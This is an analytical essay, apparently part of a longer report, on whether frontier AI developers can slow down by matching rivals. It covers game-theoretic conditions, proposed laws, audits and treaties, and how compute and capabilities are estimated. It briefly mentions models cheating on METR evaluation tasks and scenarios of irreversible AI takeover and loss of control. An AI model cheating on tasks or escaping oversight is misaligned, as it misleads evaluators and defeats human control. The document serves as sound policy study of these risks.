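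Suppose both begin by holding back, and each will race permanently once it finds out that the other has raced. If both keep holding back, each receives R every month, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If one of them starts racing in secret and the other takes k months to respond, the first gets T for k months and P from then on:

T(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + δ^k P / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good as racing if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

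R ≥ T − δ^k (T − P)

which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is what a developer gains each month by racing while its rival still holds back. The denominator is what it loses each month, compared with racing alone, once the rival races too. As k grows, the punishment comes later and δ^k shrinks, until the threat no longer outweighs the immediate gain.

Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. The fraction is 2/4 = 0.5. Restraint survives a lag of six months, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, but fails at seven months, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

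| Assumptions | Longest lag that restraint survives |
|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9 | 6 months |
| The same, but developers are more patient (δ = 0.95) | 13 months |
| The same, but racing alone is worth more (T = 9) | 2 months |
| The same, but mutual racing is much worse (P = −3) | 13 months |

Nobody knows the real payoffs, so six months is only an illustration. The formula explains why a price-matching guarantee works so well in theory. An instant response means k = 0, so δ^k = 1, which is always greater than the fraction. The formula also helps explain why the people who most fear an AI race can be fairly optimistic about matching. If they think mutual racing would be disastrous and expect their rivals to agree, the threat of it can deter a rival even if the response would come after a long lag.

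The lag in the formula includes both the time a developer takes to detect its rival's move and the time it takes to respond. In the six-month example, a developer that needs two months to prepare a larger training run must notice the move within four months. The formula also assumes that racing alone for k months does not settle the contest, since a developer that has already lost cannot punish the rival that raced ahead.

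Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee restraint. If each developer expects the other to race, both will race, however quickly they can detect each other's moves. They still need something like Schelling's focal points or Osgood's first steps so that each expects the other to hold back.

### Mistaken alarms

The argument so far assumes that each developer sees exactly what the other did, after a delay. In practice, a developer will sometimes believe that its rival is racing when the rival is holding back. If both play tit for tat, copying the other's last move, one false alarm makes the first developer race for a month, the second copies it the next month, and they keep taking turns. Another mistake can make both race at once. However rare the mistakes are, in the long run the pair spend equal time in each of the four possible combinations of moves. If holding back alone has a payoff of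 0, their average payoff falls from 3 to (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25.

Research on prisoner's dilemmas with noise (occasional errors) therefore favours more forgiving strategies. Nowak and Sigmund, in *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992), simulated populations whose members copied successful strategies and sometimes made mistakes. Strict tit for tat helped cooperation start but then gave way to a generous version, which overlooked about a third of the other player's defections. Wu and Axelrod, in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), replayed an earlier computer tournament with a 1% chance that any move would come out wrong. Generosity and contrition both did well. A contrite player who defects by accident accepts the other's retaliation without hitting back. Contrition helps a developer that has accidentally exceeded its own limit. Generosity is more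 useful when a developer has misjudged its rival, because the developer may not know it has made a mistake. Osgood's advice to continue for a while even if the rival does not respond has a similar effect.

Forgiveness makes the lag longer, though. Suppose a developer checks on its rival every month and has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If it abandons restraint at the first alarm, it has only a 54% chance of still holding back after a year, even if its rival holds back throughout. If it waits for two alarms in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance rises to about 97%. But waiting for a second check adds a month to k, and in the earlier example one extra month makes the lag too long for restraint to last. The errors are probably not independent either, because a developer that relies on a faulty source one month may well rely on it again the next.

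### Making restraint pay

A developer can tolerate a longer lag if racing alone is not much more attractive than mutual restraint. The "race to the top" that Amodei describes could make racing alone less attractive by comparison. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He says that "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

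This mechanism works without companies monitoring each other, because they notice when they lose recruits. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of hiring, which gives no figures, and the practices that spread this way are probably those that staff like and that require little sacrifice from the company. A company that gave up compute might lose recruits instead, because researchers need compute for their work. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by frontier AI employees, shows that many staff want a slower pace, but it asks for coordinated action, and its signatories did not promise to choose their employers on that basis. Chinese developers recruit from a partly different pool, so the effect on them is probably weaker.

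Rendall and colleagues suggest a way for states to cooperate that depends less on matching. No state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about making AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that sharing safety research would also signal a wish to avoid a race. The signal seems fairly weak, since a state can share such research and still develop AI as fast as it can.

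They also doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence and warn that talk of a race could provoke it to start racing. If both sides preferred mutual restraint to racing alone, as in the assurance game, T would be below R, and restraint would survive any lag.

### The risk of going first

A developer that holds back first may fall behind. Supporters of unilateral disarmament faced the same objection during the Cold War. According to *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay on their strategy, they accepted that disarming carried military risks but thought those risks were fewer and smaller than the dangers of a continued arms build-up. People who weigh the dangers differently will not find this answer convincing.

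Osgood's reply is easier to accept. If the first step is small and reversible, a developer loses little when its rival ignores it. Suppose two developers each double their training compute every six months, and one pauses for two weeks. Its compute ends up about 5% below where it would have been, and it can return to its usual pace if the rival doesn't respond.

But a developer that returns to its usual pace does not recover the progress it lost. If AI-driven research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same two-week pause would leave the developer about 29% behind. A company might also lose customers or staff who do not return. The faster AI improves, the harder it is to find a meaningful step that a developer can reverse with little loss.

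A step can also be too small for anyone to notice. If a rival can estimate a developer's training compute only to within 50%, it is unlikely to detect a 10% cut. The developer would need to make a much larger cut to be sure that others saw it, and a cut that large might be dangerous to make alone. Poor visibility therefore makes the first step riskier and lengthens the detection lag. Announcing the step helps only if the rival believes the announcement. For example, an outsider has no obvious way to tell whether Anthropic is keeping its 14-day wait, unless evaluators inside the company can confirm it.

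Adelman shared part of the worry about going first. He wrote that no labour union would scrap its strike fund and abandon its demands one by one to create a good climate for negotiations. He expected the Soviet Union to accept any unconditional concession and give nothing in return. A matching pledge avoids some of this problem because it comes with a warning that the restraint will end if the rival races. Anthropic's two unconditional steps of November would show that the company is willing to go first, but they would give its rivals little reason to follow.

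Restraint by matching is harder with many rivals. Schelling and Osgood were mainly concerned with two superpowers, whereas Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working towards artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most were presumably far from the frontier. But if several leading developers each promise to hold back only as long as all the others do, one that ignores the arrangement can set the rest racing again.

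## The cases for verified limits and for keeping pace with rivals

When developers restrain themselves only by matching their rivals, one defector can undo that restraint. Some critics therefore conclude that someone must check or enforce the limits, or that developers should stop altogether. Others conclude that a careful developer has to keep up with its rivals, even if it would rather slow down.

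### Limits in law

Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own, but its chief executive does not think voluntary steps are enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his argument that compliance has to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because one company that fails to comply could endanger the public. A matching pledge covers only the companies that make one, and the most reckless company is probably the least likely to do so.

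Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as loss of control, and regulators could block a release or a training run. An agency would also set capability thresholds and stop any company that passed one without improving safety to match. Amodei suggests no values for these thresholds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei had also considered limiting the compute companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

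Under this law, a company's safeguards would determine whether it could move ahead, whether it was leading or trailing its rivals. A company with weak safeguards would have to stop even if all its rivals had passed it.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), one critic, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut AI down. He also expects the big companies to write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out. Amodei answers the first objection by proposing a defined procedure that regulators must follow before they block anything.

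To deal with foreign developers, Amodei would combine the law with export controls on chips and limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad.

### Audits within one country

The AI Futures Project has worked out several ways for the US government to slow its own companies, all of which rely on auditors with extensive access. It would have the government start with the simplest and move towards better but harder ones, either compute shares or the rule about older models.

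| Proposal | Example of the rule | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | Whether the company is training anything |
| Compute shares | At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | How the company uses its chips |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models are doing AI research |
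| Risk limit | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | How dangerous the company's work is |

Compute shares would leave 5% of compute for making models more capable. A company might try to disguise capabilities research as safety research, so the project would make it publish the code and results of that research. A company that cheated would then pay for research that also benefited its competitors. The nine-month rule would slow progress most if AI research were accelerating fast, so people who doubt that research will accelerate would lose little by accepting the rule.

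The risk limit comes from an example in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and pacing cuts this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach a 40% risk after about 17 months. The project calls the 40% limit enormously high, and compares it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that US regulators allow for aircraft.

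The project suggests that if every company trusted the same risk assessments, they could voluntarily ease off step by step, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It considers this very fragile, since any frontier company could defect. But on this view, an unverified matching pledge mainly lacks a measurement that rivals believe, and outside assessors could supply one without a treaty.

### Plan A and inspected chips

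The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. It estimates that slowing down in one country would gain a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or decades. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

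hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the order of events. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the world pauses new training runs, probably by restricting chips to running existing models. Training resumes after long negotiations, under rules that make frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, move them to licensed data centres, and let each other send auditors, so that neither would have to rely on the other's declarations. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop.

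The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they could complete a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days, if someone could gather them unnoticed. Even this elaborate scheme would therefore need intelligence agencies to watch for secret projects, which would become more dangerous the longer the pause lasted.

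To deal with open cheating, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", or keeping data centres vulnerable so that each side can destroy the other's if the deal collapses. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that this would keep the peace, because nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike. Vulnerable data centres might instead tempt a government to seize them or attack during a false alarm.

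The destruction is meant to solve a problem that Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes. Computing power would build up during the slowdown, so if the deal failed, the race that followed would be much faster than if nobody had slowed down. Someone who thinks the race is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway has much less to lose from this than someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual.

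### A treaty with fixed thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter deal, also led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

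Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (powerful Nvidia chips), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, that many would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

Scher and colleagues considered asking owners to declare their chips voluntarily but rejected the idea because some would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Inspectors also have to know where chips are before they can check what the chips are doing. Two governments that matched each other's declared compute would have the same problem, since neither would believe the other's figure.

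Matching has a further weakness if it covers only compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had required 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. Two developers could therefore keep their training compute equal and constant and still build more dangerous models every year. For this reason, the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would restrict research on AI algorithms. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which may be feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

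Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up some of AI's benefits, the United States would lose its lead, and governments could misuse the surveillance. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. That lack of political will gives supporters of matching their best reply, because a developer can announce a cap this week and a treaty could take years. The two ideas are compatible, though. Scher and colleagues would introduce their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and a matching pledge might be one of these.

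### Stopping without conditions

The mathematician Olle Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not its rivals do. He supposes that once full recursive self-improvement begins, there will be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control of it. Waiting 14 days with each generation would postpone the disaster by 84 days, and only if no progress took place during the waits. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by 360 to 540 days.

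Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait until his competitors have to do the same. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. He would therefore object to a matching pledge even if it were verified, because it makes one developer's restraint depend on another's.

If Anthropic's own work is likely to end in catastrophe, a rival's recklessness is a poor excuse for continuing. But Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. If he is right, stopping would remove a careful developer and leave the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

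The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He considers the situation so dangerous that nobody at a frontier company can rationally do capabilities research, and he thinks that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to follow. He would prefer coordination, a federal law or a treaty, but fears that these may take too long. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, though he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

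A law could impose the halt on everyone it covers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

### If competitors keep going

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, drew the opposite lesson from the lack of coordination. He told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also cites the new policy's warning that the least careful developers would set the pace if others paused. The policy adds that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This is plausible for research that needs the most capable models, since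 a company that falls behind no longer has them.

Other industries give some support to the fear that competition undermines safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and helped keep DNA research from getting ahead of safety. It concludes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. But the Boeing case also counts against a promise to keep pace, because Boeing cut corners while trying not to fall behind.

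Kaplan's argument is strongest against a long pause by one company. A leader that is three months ahead can pause for two months and still lead. If it pauses for a year, others will lead for the last nine months. His argument is weaker against a pledge that lets the company resume as soon as a rival catches up.

It also supports regulation at least as well as it supports keeping up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down without regulators. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks companies feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. He proposes an industry consortium that would fund independent evaluators and enforce coordinated delays. It would need an antitrust exemption because,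 as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns, a court could see such an arrangement as competitors agreeing to restrict output.

### The argument from China

A US law or consortium would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Homeland Security News Wire reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Freedom Bunker ridicules the idea that China would adopt a speed limit of its own. Amodei also cites the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first as a reason not to stop, but he thinks there is room to slow down.

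How much room the United States has to slow down depends on its lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from US models. Scher and colleagues think a US pause would gain only about six months.

A leader can spend its lead on a complete pause or on a longer period of slower work. Suppose it is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its rival's speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − s months each month, so it lasts for L / (1 − s) months. At full speed, the leader would have made the same progress in s × L / (1 − s) months. The difference is the delay it has gained:

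L / (1 − s) − sL / (1 − s) = L

A leading developer cannot delay the frontier by more than its lead without falling behind, however it spreads out the slowdown. With a six-month lead, for example, it could work at half speed for a year, making six months' progress in that time. The delay can be longer if the rival learns from the leader and therefore slows down too.

People disagree about whether six months or a year would be enough. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers used them to improve alignment. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and so will probably require China's cooperation. If he is right, promising to stay ahead of China means giving up most of the safety that a slowdown could achieve.

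Racing may not preserve the US lead. The AI Futures Project points out that US companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after a US company trains it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead than racing would. China might also slow down for its own safety, although nobody can count on that.

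### Deterrence between states

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an arrangement in which states preserve a balance of AI capabilities by threatening sabotage. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project, and this threat should deter states from trying. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let other states see what happens inside them.

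Deterrence does not work well against terrorists, so *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of the proposal, recommends that powerful states keep track of advanced chips. It argues that they would have good reason to do so, much as the United States benefits if Russia knows where Russian nuclear material is.

A state can take part only if it understands its rivals' projects and can disrupt them, so it must not fall too far behind. But it does not have to promise restraint, because the threat of disruption by its rivals restrains it instead. Companies have no lawful equivalent, since they may not sabotage each other's data centres.

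Friedman's objection to vulnerable data centres also applies here. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes that plan's compute destruction as a version of the same deterrence, and in both cases a government could attack after mistaking ordinary training for a bid for dominance. The threshold is also vague compared with an agreed limit on the number of operations, because rivals might disagree about when a state's progress becomes a bid for dominance.

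### Why a floor and not a cap

People who worry about reckless competitors, China or an unequal balance of power all treat falling behind as a serious danger. A developer that shares their worry has a reason to promise a matching floor, which commits it to staying at least level with its rival. That worry alone gives it no reason to promise a cap, which would stop it from going further than its rival but would not oblige it to catch up. If the rival will continue regardless, holding back achieves little, and a cap would prevent the developer from building a lead that it could later use to work on safety.

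The arguments do not rule out a cap, though. A developer could promise to match its rival but never exceed it. To reject such a cap, the developer needs another reason to be ahead. It might think, as Amodei does, that leaders have more influence on how others behave, or it might want a reserve in case its rival is further ahead than it seems.

### Where the views part

A developer that pledges to match its rivals needs to see their advances early enough to respond. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives supporters of matching some encouragement, because it describes large-scale compute as detectable and easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Advocates of inspections reply that seeing a data centre does not show what its chips are computing. Poor visibility also strengthens the case for keeping pace, since a developer that cannot tell whether its rival is racing may prefer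 to assume it is.

People also disagree about how much a developer would gain by breaking out. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that whoever controls a superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly on power", though it notes that this would probably require overcoming other countries' nuclear deterrents. If the gain were that large, the threat of matching would not sustain restraint. In the repeated game described earlier, with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint and 1 for joint racing, suppose that racing alone is worth 100 a month instead of 5. Restraint then requires δ^k to be at least 97/99, or about 0.98. With δ = 0.9, restraint fails even if the rival responds after a single month.

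If Häggström is right, the winner would lose control of what it had built and so gain nothing by winning. A developer that believed this would not want to pull ahead, even without a rival's threat to deter it. But a developer with more confidence in its own methods would still want to win.

The remaining disagreement is about developers' promises. Amodei and the AI Futures Project want outsiders to check them and governments to enforce them. Kaplan's reasoning implies that a company should not make a binding promise that would let reckless competitors take over. Supporters of matching rely less on promises than on each developer's fear of how its rival would respond, but an unverified pledge gives the rival little evidence that the developer making it is holding back now.

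## What a developer can see of its rivals, and what that knowledge does

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a frontier developer without its help, but mostly about its buildings and finished products. Large data centres are hard to hide, investors expect some figures, and anyone with an account can test a released model. None of this directly shows how capable a rival's best model is today, which a developer that has pledged to match its rivals would most like to know.

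### Data centres seen from above

The research group Epoch AI publishes free estimates of the computing power in the world's largest AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how it makes them. Researchers learn of a site from the news, a company announcement or their earlier work, and then examine satellite photographs of it. AI chips give off so much heat that most modern sites have rows of large fans beside the buildings or on their roofs. The researchers count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that, roughly how much power the equipment inside can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

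The researchers then convert power into a number of chips. They usually infer the type of chip from what the company was buying about a quarter earlier. They express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many operations per second. A wrong guess about the chip can cause a large error. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a site drawing 100 MW could hold about 69,000 H100s, or about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which would do the work of 121,000 H100s.

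Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Some buildings are harder to estimate. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. When the researchers mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

A bigger problem is the data centers that public trackers haven't found. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Sites below 100 MW are easy to miss and could together hold a lot of compute. Local governments in the United States often post building and air-quality permits online, which reveal a site's planned power, but practice varies a good deal there and even more abroad. A rich developer may see more than the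 public does. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the firm SemiAnalysis sells companies its own data center model, which also draws on satellite images.

Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 99 sites with 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), at 1,246 MW and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A slightly earlier version listed it at 946 MW and 1.1 million, and ranked an Amazon site in Indiana first by power. New equipment may have come into use, or the researchers may have obtained better evidence. In either case, the target for a developer matching the largest site would have risen by about a third in a short time.

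Satellites give good early warning because they show land clearing and construction, and the largest sites take months to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says developers go from empty land to a working site in under two years. But estimates of current capacity go out of date quickly. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, so on that trend a three-month-old figure for the record would be about 26% too low.

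Seeing a site doesn't reveal who is using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. SpaceX now rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI business. A developer that pledged to match SpaceXAI's chips might therefore count some that Anthropic is using.

The same methods work in China, though with less help from public documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI described that as 7% of Colossus 2, but the newer figure for Colossus 2 makes it 5.5%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to learn how China uses compute, the US government needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which sellers identify who is using their compute.

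### Chip sales, accounts and leaks

Chip makers' financial accounts give a rough worldwide total of AI chips delivered. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines revenue, prices and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips each maker has delivered. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips. They count chips that are ready to install, many of which may not be running yet.

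It is hard to infer any one developer's compute from worldwide chip sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Sales figures are more useful for checking the satellite work, because they show how many chips researchers have yet to locate. They also show a large gap between countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips sold in recent years.

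The best evidence of a single developer's computing capacity is often its own reporting. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly reported its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 GW for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. For other developers, Epoch AI combines sources such as financial filings, analysts' estimates and satellite imagery.

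| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The interval for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses.

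Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity rests partly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had a reason to distort that figure, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. Reported spending on cloud computing suggests a wider gap, with Anthropic paying $6.8 billion in 2025, only 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips, or the two figures may count different things.

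Suppose OpenAI had promised to stay within 10% of Anthropic's installed compute. Given the 90% interval for Anthropic's compute, OpenAI's limit could have been anywhere from 0.93 million to 1.89 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's estimated total of 1.74 million could have been within the limit or nearly double it.

These figures also arrive late. Epoch AI published its estimates for December 2025 nine months later, in September 2026. It calculates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, and at that rate it would have nearly tripled in those nine months.

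### From installed compute to a trained model

A developer's total stock of chips sets only a very loose upper limit on its largest training run. If OpenAI had run all the chips it had in December 2025 for a year at 30% of their peak speed, it could have performed about 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for about eighty training runs of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP each. But OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and Epoch AI estimates that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

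Outsiders can estimate training compute fairly well when a developer discloses its model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token of text. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures by six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP).

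The leading US companies no longer publish such details, so an outsider has to estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the fraction of peak speed that the chips reached in practice. If the outsider knows that a company used exactly 100,000 H100s, but only that the run lasted 60 to 120 days at 20% to 40% of peak speed, the total could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Often the outsider won't even know the type of chip. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform. It found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, that had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although journalists and analysts have widely reported that DeepSeek uses them too.

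Even an exact figure for training compute would not show how capable a model is. In September 2025 Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI had used a smaller model and put more of its effort into the later stages of training, yet GPT-5 was more capable. A rival tracking only training compute would have thought that OpenAI's newer model was less capable.

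A developer could try to correct for better methods, but nobody knows exactly how fast they improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Over that interval, a rival might need anywhere from a third to a twenty-eighth of the original compute to reach the same performance two years later. This uncertainty is as large as any in the satellite data, and it grows with time because errors in the estimated rate compound.

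### What tests of released models show

Testing a rival's model avoids the need to estimate its capability from compute. Anyone can do it within days of a release, and many independent groups do. But the results depend on which tests they use and how they score them.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half its attempts. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, so a pledge that named METR's time horizon as its measure without saying how to score such runs would let the developer choose the figure it preferred.

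A developer worried about what a model can do honestly would treat cheating as failure, while one more worried about loss of control might see skilful cheating as a dangerous ability in itself. Developers making the pledge would have to state in advance which of these it was meant to track.

Comparisons between companies also vary by benchmark. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reproduces the scores that Anthropic published for its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos scored 97.6% on mathematical olympiad problems, up from 42.3% for Anthropic's previous best model. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already reached 95.2%, so Anthropic was hardly ahead on this test. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, Mythos led GPT-5.4 by 77.8% to 57.7%.

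A composite index smooths out some of these differences but involves new choices that are harder to see. Anthropic reported that Mythos rose above the trend of its earlier models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes tests that are not public, so outsiders could not reproduce the result exactly. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, recounts that the writer Ramez Naam rescaled the scores and concluded that Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead, while progress in the field as a whole had not sped up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this analysis meant much. Naam's comparison is at least the relevant kind for a matching pledge, which depends on the distance between companies, but it is unclear whether anyone can measure that distance to within a few months.

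### Models that outsiders cannot test

A developer can run these tests only on models it can use. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, so its rivals could not test it, and Anthropic's later account of that period is the best public example of how far a released model can lag behind an internal one. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's explanation that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos until June, by which time the company had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

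Rivals had some information for part of the four months, because Anthropic published its test results on 7 April. Before then, a developer trying to match Anthropic's best publicly known model would have been aiming at the weaker one. Afterwards, it had Anthropic's scores but could not check them, and full independent testing had to wait until June.

In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. This came about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model, six after it published the scores and four after the general release. Even people who accept Anthropic's comparison could therefore put the Chinese lag in this skill at anywhere from four to eight months, so a pledge would have to specify which date counts.

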